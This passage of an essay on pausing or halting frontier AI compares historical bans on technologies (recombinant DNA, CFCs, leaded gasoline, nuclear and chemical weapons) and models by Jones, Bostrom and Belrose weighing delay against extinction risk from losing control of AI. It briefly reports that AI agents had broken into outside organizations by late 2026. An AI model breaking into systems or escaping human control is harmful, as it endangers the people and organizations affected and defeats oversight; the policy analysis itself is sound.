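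A government could technically withdraw all hosted models above a certain level of ability, but this would be much less useful because open-weight models were only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. Withdrawing everything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro would undo roughly one autumn's progress. To go back further, the government would have to act against open-weight models too. It could then make strong AI inconvenient for the public to use, but could not be sure of keeping it from a criminal gang or a foreign army.

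Any withdrawal is easier with advance notice. OpenAI failed to remove GPT-4o overnight but succeeded after six months in which people moved to other models. In a reversal, users would have nothing better to move to, but businesses with notice could at least train staff and find older software. An emergency would leave no time for that, so hospitals and utilities would need to have practiced working without AI.

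The only reliable time to act on an open-weight model is before its weights are published. Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, for that reason, and the company released it a month later, in August 2025.

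## What happened when other technologies were stopped or withdrawn

People have stopped some technologies before anyone used them and withdrawn others after decades of nearly universal use. This was easiest when there was a good substitute or when few people wanted the technology. No great power in the cases below gave up a technology it expected to decide its contest with a rival, and President Trump, for one, thinks AI is such a technology.

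### Three stops in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues pointed out that the bacterium might escape. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would link the genes of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have ignored it.

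The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They kept a ban on a few of the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976. The accidents people had feared didn't happen, and officials soon began relaxing the rules. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

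Someone who wants a short AI pause could copy a lot from Berg's letter. It specified which experiments to pause, and the few people able to do them mostly knew one another. But hardly anyone was making money from the work yet. Genentech, which first made the insulin, was founded in 1976, after the pause ended. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* expresses doubt that a taboo of this kind would work as well in AI, where many people have already invested their careers.

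The halt on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34 for a non-binding declaration against it. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet there is no good evidence that anyone there or elsewhere has cloned a person.

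The danger to the child is one reason nobody has cloned humans. The Scottish team needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. Sandberg's simpler explanation, in *Differential Technology Development*, is that very few people want a clone. If he is right, human cloning is weak evidence that a ban can hold against strong demand.

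Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, is harder to stop because parents might want it. In December 2015, an international meeting of scientists declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

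Both sides of the argument about stopping technology cite this case. Sandberg lists it among his examples of the rule that if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, cites the same experiment but points out how little anyone pursues the technology, even though it could make countries more competitive and they have never formally coordinated to avoid it. Both are right about the facts, but they differ over how many violations it takes for a ban to count as a failure.

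A ban on gene-editing babies succeeds if it stops nearly everyone, because a violation harms the children it produces and, at worst, their descendants. AI Impacts warns that stopping nearly everyone may not be enough for AI. Two nuclear power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A halt on superintelligence that worked as well as the norm against editing babies might therefore be inadequate. The world also learned of the gene-edited twins only after they were born.

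### Two products of the same inventor, and German reactors

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped create two of the most harmful products of the twentieth century. In 1921, he and his colleagues at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1928, he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that made refrigerators much safer because they were neither flammable nor toxic. Governments eventually withdrew both products, but they took far longer to withdraw lead.

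In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required them to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

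The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate, and DuPont, the largest producer, could sell replacements. Governments acted before scientists had fully established what caused the ozone loss over Antarctica, although scientists had already observed the loss.

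Violations of the CFC ban could also be detected without entering a factory, because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, whereas AI training leaves no such trace. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell back. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those as well.

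In October 1924, five workers died after making a lead additive for gasoline at a New Jersey refinery, and companies briefly stopped selling it. A government committee then found no reason to ban it, and for the next half-century people burned it in almost every car. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that exposure to the lead lowered people's IQs by nearly a billion points in total, a small loss for each of a very large number of people.

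American regulators began reducing lead in gasoline in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were installing to clean up exhaust. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, nearly 97 years after the refinery deaths. Refiners had known of other ways to prevent knocking since the 1920s, but lead was cheaper. That modest commercial advantage kept lead in use, despite the workers' deaths, until carmakers had their own reasons to want it gone.

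Germany phased out nuclear power. In 2010, it had 17 reactors, which supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the government closed eight and set dates for closing the others. The last three shut down on April 15, 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis. The government agreed to pay the four owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

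The German case is good evidence that a rich democracy can give up a working technology worth billions. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries rejecting nuclear power forgo between $1 billion and $10 billion a year and lose between 1,000 and 10,000 lives, because other sources of electricity pollute more. But Germany could use coal, gas, imports and renewables instead. Closing its reactors also meant they could no longer melt down, regardless of what France did with its own, whereas giving up AI would still leave Germans exposed to a dangerous model trained in another country.

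### The failed plan for the atomic bomb

The closest precedent for an international halt on AI is a plan from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In March, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and oversee every nuclear facility. Physicists would still know how to build a bomb, but they could not build one without uranium. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, the committee also wanted the authority to do advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognize a new threat.

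President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. Under his version, countries that broke the rules would face sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was in place. Baruch told the United Nations on June 14 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

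The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first and controls afterward. Each government asked the other to take the first risk. The Americans feared that the Soviets would build a bomb in secret. The Soviets were doing so, with the help of information stolen from Los Alamos, and they tested it in August 1949. The two countries and their rivals and allies went on to build well over 50,000 nuclear weapons.

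Baruch's veto clause was only one reason the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the American and Soviet governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests worldwide. By mid-1946, the American administration had itself given up whatever hope it had in the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe still think the episode should widen our sense of what is possible, because a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history seriously considered giving it up.

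The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on AI would let the United States and China each keep a veto, so it avoids the clause in Baruch's plan that the Soviets hated most. Its enforcement is weaker as a result, but it has a better chance of being accepted than Baruch's plan, which had none. The history of uranium is less encouraging for anyone who wants to control AI through chips. Experts thought uranium was rare in 1946, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer practical.

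Governments later limited nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have agreed never to acquire them, and nine countries have them today. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one explanation for why this treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed, which is that by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites the later START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive monitoring despite deep mistrust.

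Those agreements came when neither side would have gained much from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and that AI has no obvious point after which further advances add little. A country that leads in AI may always want to extend its lead.

### Germs and gas

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly building Biopreparat, an organization that eventually employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments understood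 the size of the program only after one of its directors defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

Negotiations to add inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for the lack of verification: both governments and private companies have a stake in biology, researchers around the world can do the work, and most of the equipment has peaceful uses. All three are also true of AI, although advanced AI development, unlike biology, needs data centers that draw as much power as a town.

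Chemical weapons are a more hopeful case, but banning and destroying them took a very long time. Governments agreed in 1899 not to fire shells filled with poison gas and then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade using chemical weapons but not owning them. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required countries to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 metric tons. The United States destroyed the last of it on July 7, 2023, in Kentucky, more than a decade after the final deadline.

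That figure covers only what governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tons, but international inspectors later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The convention has still made these weapons much rarer. Its inspectors also routinely visit commercial chemical plants, which weakens the excuse that dual-use industries are impossible to inspect. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), it is one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that require verification, and countries have abandoned the other, which covered conventional forces in Europe.

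An inspector can confirm that a chemical shell has been destroyed by watching workers drain it and burn its contents, but nobody can confirm the destruction of a trained AI model this way, partly because, as Peter Barnett notes, ordinary training already leaves copies of the weights on many chips.

### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then chose to give up this superior weapon and go back to the sword, until Western warships arrived in the 1850s. Perrin hoped readers worried about nuclear weapons would see that a country could give up a weapon it already had. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns among its examples of technological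 delay.

Historians of Japan have doubted this story for decades. The shoguns licensed gun-making and restricted who could own guns, but they never abolished them, and regional lords kept arsenals. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell describes guns as a common farm tool that villagers used to drive boar and deer from their crops. Farmers may have owned more guns than the samurai did.

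Guns mattered less in Japan because there was almost no war. After the shogun's army put down a rebellion in 1638, the country had two centuries of peace, with one dominant government and no nearby enemy that forced it to improve its weapons. When foreign warships appeared, the Japanese rearmed quickly. The case shows only that people neglect a weapon when they have nobody to fight, which makes it a poor model for rivals like the United States and China.

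Other famous bans are equally doubtful. Sandberg thinks there is little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, and that Europeans may have exaggerated the ban to explain what they saw as the empire's backwardness.

### Forgotten cases and unwanted ones

Grace and Maas both argue that people see technology as unstoppable because they overlook the technologies that were never built. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, and most of the 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programs that were considered or begun. Histories say more about failed arms treaties than about weapons that were never developed past the design stage. Later generations may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

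Grace adds examples from medicine. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s into the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Millions of people needed it, so if economic forces were as strong as determinists believe, someone should have tried sooner.

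Such lists can, however, overstate how often people have shown restraint. Some of the technologies on them disappeared because they were useless, too expensive or worse than an alternative. For example, a nuclear-powered aircraft needs heavy shielding to protect its crew, unlike a bomber that refuels in the air. Maas also suggests that electric cars lost to gasoline cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw gasoline as more masculine, but the electric cars' heavy, slow-charging batteries seem enough to explain it.

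AI Impacts has tried to deal with this problem through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. A product that loses money doesn't count. The project has investigated three cases: nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

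Geoengineering looks like the most impressive example of restraint. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small outdoor experiments, although AI Impacts estimates that the technology could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. A taboo that depends on a small scientific community can be strong, but one respected member can end it. Scientists hardly published on geoengineering for decades, until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen did so in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

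Nobody could collect those trillions, because a cooler planet benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* finds that the net benefit would be marginal even for oil companies, which might seem to have the best reason to pay for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to strong temptation. AI companies don't have this difficulty, because they can charge for access.

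Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, raised another objection in a comment on Grace's essay. He thought her examples of slowing AI down differed too much to count as one thing. They range from cutting investment in chips to persuading researchers to switch to safety work. The precedents also have little in common, except that people have less of each technology than they might. They include a vaccine waiting for regulators, a weapon that generals don't want, and a chemical that 198 parties to a treaty have agreed to stop making.

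For these reasons nobody can calculate a success rate for bans, because the result would depend on which failures historians recorded and which successes were judged too easy to count. The cases are more useful for working out which conditions helped bans succeed.

### Where AI fits

The table compares the cases on five features. It leaves out Japan, where there was no real ban to compare.

| Case and result | Substitute | Are violations visible? | Producers | Advantage of continuing | Was harm already evident? |
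|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: paused for seven months | Other experiments | Only when published | A small field | Scientific fame, little money yet | No |
| Human cloning: no confirmed case | Fertility treatment, adoption | Hardly, before a birth | Few skilled teams | Very small | In animals |
| Heritable gene editing: broken in 2018 | Embryo screening, for most diseases | Hardly, before a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Small and slow to arrive | In laboratory embryos |
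| CFCs: almost entirely withdrawn | Yes, within a few years | Yes, in the air | A handful of large companies | Moderate, commercial | Yes, though the cause was unproven |
| Leaded gasoline: withdrawn from cars after a century | Yes, at a higher price | Yes, in the fuel | Few additive makers, many refineries | Modest, commercial | Yes, from 1924 |
| German nuclear power: withdrawn | Coal, gas, imports, renewables | Yes | Four companies | Moderate, commercial | Yes, in other countries |
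| Atomic bombs, 1946: not stopped | None | Tests yes, secret work no | One country, with a second close behind | Decisive, military | Yes |
| Biological weapons: banned, then secretly built | Nuclear weapons | No | Several countries | Doubtful, military | Mostly feared |
| Chemical weapons: declared stocks destroyed | Other weapons | Partly, with inspectors | Eight declared owners | Small against a prepared army | Yes |
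| **Training new frontier models** | Existing models, for today's uses | Yes at large sites, less so as methods improve | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Very large, military and commercial | Partly |
| **AI models already released** | Weaker or older models | Yes if hosted, hardly if open-weight | Anyone with a copy and a few chips | Large, and already part of people's work | Partly |

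Training new frontier models resembles making CFCs in the first three features, since people could keep using the models they have, the largest sites are hard to hide, and a few companies do most of the training. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, as frontier training does. But he also finds that they work when few people want the technology and a single authority makes the decision, and AI meets neither condition.

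The fourth feature is the serious obstacle. In 1946, only one country made the atomic bomb and everyone could see the harm it did, but its military advantage was enough to defeat the plan. Chemical and biological weapons were much easier to renounce because commanders found them unreliable and had more effective ones. Maas adds that past projects were easier to abandon when they were far from earning any money. AI companies can sell each improved model while they develop the next.

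Whether AI offers such an advantage depends on how dangerous it is. Grace argues that if a superintelligent machine would probably destroy the people who built it, it is worth no more to them than a machine that does nothing useful. Governments that understood this would avoid building one without a treaty, just as people avoid eating sand. The argument holds only for governments that believe the warning. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 5% may still decide the weapon is worth the risk. Better evidence of the danger would therefore do more for a halt than a better inspection system, because it would make governments less tempted to cheat.

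The harm from AI is only partly evident. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into outside organizations, but AI had caused nothing on the scale of Hiroshima or the ozone hole. AI Impacts found that, years or decades later, opponents of nuclear power still cited Fukushima and opponents of risky medical trials still cited the Tuskegee syphilis study. It also found that the public's response to such events is hard to steer. Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument against all reactors. Even when harm is evident, a ban can take generations, as it did with lead.

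Nothing in the table is a good counterpart to a released model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies, whereas an old refrigerator holds a fixed amount of CFCs. The nearest precedent may be encryption software, which the US government treated as a munition and tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s. The effort failed, and Sandberg attributes this largely to how easily people could carry code across borders. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* concludes more generally that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of one that already exists.

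### "The future of AI is already written"

Vinge claimed in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban on superhuman machines. The strongest recent version of this view is in *The future of AI is already written*, by Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, and that bans only delay the result. (Peter Barnett, who works on halting AI, is a different person.)

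Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as they become possible, often in several places. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Separate civilizations also converged. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found cities, irrigation and currency much like their own.

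The aluminum case shows that Hall would have achieved nothing by holding back alone. France and the United States never tried forbidding the process and watching every smelter, so the case doesn't show whether a joint ban would have worked. The three founders also estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained the model. They present this as evidence that nobody can stop progress, but it also suggests that developers are waiting for chips. If so, a cap on computing power would hold them back, at least until they found more efficient methods.

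Matthew Barnett and colleagues respond to the best-known counterexamples by arguing that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had other ways to make electricity, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons the relevant test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it.

The point about substitutes fits the cases well, but nuclear weapons only partly support determinism. The great powers all built them, as the theory predicts, while dozens of countries that could have built them did not. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Many of the countries that held back had an American promise of protection, which substituted for a bomb of their own. An offer to share the benefits of AI safely might similarly restrain smaller countries, though it would not restrain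 the two that lead.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that the theory cannot be disproved. If a technology appears, its defenders say it was inevitable, and if it doesn't, they say it offered no decisive advantage or that its time has not yet come. This is a fair criticism of how they handle cloning. He also notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that governments made renewable energy cheap by subsidizing it long before it could compete. The renewable energy example is better, but it shows people speeding up a technology they wanted, which is easier than stopping one that others want.

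He is less convincing when he asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers for something that will happen anyway. The founders say that people can hasten the outcome but can't prevent it, so hiring engineers is consistent with their view. Kulveit makes a deeper objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He argues that humanity is not yet good at making decisions together but has improved, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. The Montreal Protocol is an example of such a choice, although it concerned products such as spray cans and refrigerators.

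The founders of Mechanize concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, but they argue that people can't forgo it permanently. Sandberg is nearly as pessimistic about permanent bans, but thinks delay can be valuable because it gives people time to develop safety measures before the danger arrives. Anyone who wants superintelligence never to exist therefore has to refute the determinists' argument, but someone who wants ten more years for alignment research could accept most of it and still ask for a pause.

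## What stopping would cost, and what it might save

Even if every country kept to a ten-year pause for alignment research, people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and the survivors would be poorer than they could have been. But extinction would kill everyone, so a short pause can be expected to save more lives than it loses if it makes extinction even slightly less likely. It is harder to tell whether a pause would reduce that risk, and some opponents think it would increase it.

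### The price of a year

Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year then costs 6 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by

6 million / 8.2 billion = 0.00073

or about 0.07 percentage points. A fall from 5% to 4.93% would be enough.

Six million is an illustration, not a forecast. It is about a tenth of all deaths, since Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

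| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Length of delay | Who counts | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 1 year | People alive now | 0.007 points |
| 6 million | 1 year | People alive now | 0.07 points |
| 62 million | 1 year | People alive now | 0.76 points |
| 6 million | 10 years | People alive now | 0.7 points |
| 6 million | 50 years | People alive now | 3.7 points |
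| 6 million | 1 year | Also 100 billion future people | 0.006 points |

The first column should count only the extra lives that better AI would save, because people could keep using existing models during a pause. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most patients. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold further. If each patient saved would gain 10 years and extinction would take 40 from the average person, the second row falls to 0.02 points.

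Counting future generations makes extinction far worse, but waiting could still do harm, because AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. If a year without AI carried an extra 0.1% chance of extinction from those causes, a one-year pause would have to lower the extinction risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the two kinds of risk and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI.

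Nobody can measure a change of 0.07 points. For a short pause, the medical harm from delay matters much less than whether the pause raises or lowers the risk. A permanent halt is different, because that harm grows every year.

### What investors stood to lose

On September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%. SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slowed, the big technology companies could stop building data centers and profit from the ones they had. Their chip suppliers would lose orders.

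The fall was brief. According to 董's *从ICU到KTV*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days, then gained $3 trillion by September 25 and set a record. Oil prices and interest rates were also worrying investors on September 14. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training, so the episode is poor evidence of how a real halt would affect share prices.

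A real halt would put far more money at risk. CNA's *AI stocks bounce back after bruising selloff* reports that Morgan Stanley expects AI investment of $1.6 trillion in 2027 and that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owes $50 billion. In The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), the analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya asks who would pay for the leases, debts and power contracts if demand slowed.

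Ordinary savers would lose too, because American retirement accounts depend heavily on chip shares (Los Angeles Times, *Stocks surge and recover half of last week’s plunge*, 2026). In November, a sell-off with causes other than a halt to AI development took the S&P 500 more than 10% below its high. Even after a strong rebound on November 23, the US market was worth $5 trillion less than at its peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026).

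A small change in extinction risk outweighs even these large sums. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values an American life at about $10 million. At that rate, losing $1.6 trillion would be as bad as losing 160,000 lives, which adds 0.002 percentage points to the break-even figure. Using $1 million per life, to allow for poorer countries, would add 0.02 points instead. The greater economic loss would be the growth that better AI might have brought.

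### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones asked how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his first model, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year, compared with about 2% in American history, and carries a yearly chance δ of extinction. People should continue as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, that is about $250,000 divided by $40,000, or roughly 6. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, so people should stop immediately. If it is 1%, g/δ is 10, and they should continue until they are so rich that v(c) has risen from 6 to 10.

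How soon that happens depends on how much people value extra money. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, ending up 55 times richer after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones also tried a more cautious assumption, in which well-being has a ceiling and each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining gap. In that case, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%.

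His second model has a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the cautious assumption above corresponds to γ = 2.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
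| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the economic case for hurrying is much weaker than the medical one. Even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because money is worth less and less to people who already have plenty. Longer lives can directly offset the lives that could be lost, so doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a lot of risk.

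When γ is 2, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone from 7% to 3%. With longer lives as well, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

That result compares having AI now with never having it. If safer AI arrived ten years later, nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives. Counting them gives a strong reason to wait while safety is improving, but also not to halt forever. Jones left safety research out of the model and acknowledged that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

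### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's paper does include safety research. He compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for a disease that is otherwise fatal, and he counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once beats never launching it when

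(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97%. If it would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread because it is based on average life expectancy. At a 90% risk, the average rises to 140 years, but there is a nine-in-ten chance that everyone dies immediately. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The calculation also assumes that launching later at a lower risk is impossible.

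He therefore also calculated how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. People should wait until another year of safety work would save fewer of them than would die in the meantime. Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor short delays, since waiting achieves little in the first case and the work is soon done in the second.

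Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match a life expectancy of 40 years. But 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The best delay depends on how many people die during the wait, so his figure makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. The table compares the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at the actual death rate.

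| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom's best delay | With the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The 11 years should be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages. Even so, Bostrom's own method supports a much longer pause than his tables suggest, unless the risk is low or safety work is slow.

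His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would hurry to build it and then pause before putting it to full use. In one version of the model, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months and 25% for the next year, then much more slowly. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 16 months.

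Waiting to pause until AI is much more advanced is sensible only if someone can stop development at that point. Competition would be fiercest then, and an AI that could improve itself might become far more capable very soon after it was completed. A government that wanted the option of a late pause would have to set up inspections and controls on chips well beforehand.

On LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* worried that people would quote the paper as general support for developing AI faster, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was one part of a fuller view, and not the view he would hold all things considered.

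### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

In both models, waiting can reduce extinction risk or leave it unchanged. Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would probably increase the risk.

One reason is that chips could keep improving during a pause. The computing power a dollar could buy had been doubling every two and a half years, and at that rate developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause. If the ban ended all at once, they could quickly train models far more capable than any people had dealt with before. Belrose thought most of the danger from misaligned AI came from such sudden jumps, because people learn to correct AI by working with systems only slightly better than the last ones.

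Improvements in training methods would accumulate even faster than chips. If methods kept improving at their historical rate of 2.7 times a year, chips and methods together would give developers 3.6 times as much effective computing power after one year and nearly 600 times as much after five. A halt might slow those gains, but accumulation is a much stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one.

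Advocates of a pause can answer that governments should raise the limit in steps, as Finke proposed. Belrose anticipated this and argued that the computing power allowed would still grow unusually fast as the limit rose, and that politicians were unlikely to manage the steps carefully. A better answer is to restrict chips and research as well. Belrose assumed that a pause would leave chip development alone, as the 2023 letter would have, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would not.

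Investors' behavior also counts against the objection. If Luria is right that companies would stop building data centers, a long halt would deprive the chip industry of money, and chips would improve more slowly than Belrose expected. A one-year pause would not have this effect, because companies would have good reason to keep buying chips if they knew training would soon resume.

Belrose's other main worry was that the lead would pass to less careful developers. The least cautious researchers would work for laboratories abroad, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent foreign chips. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* describes the same problem among companies, where those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

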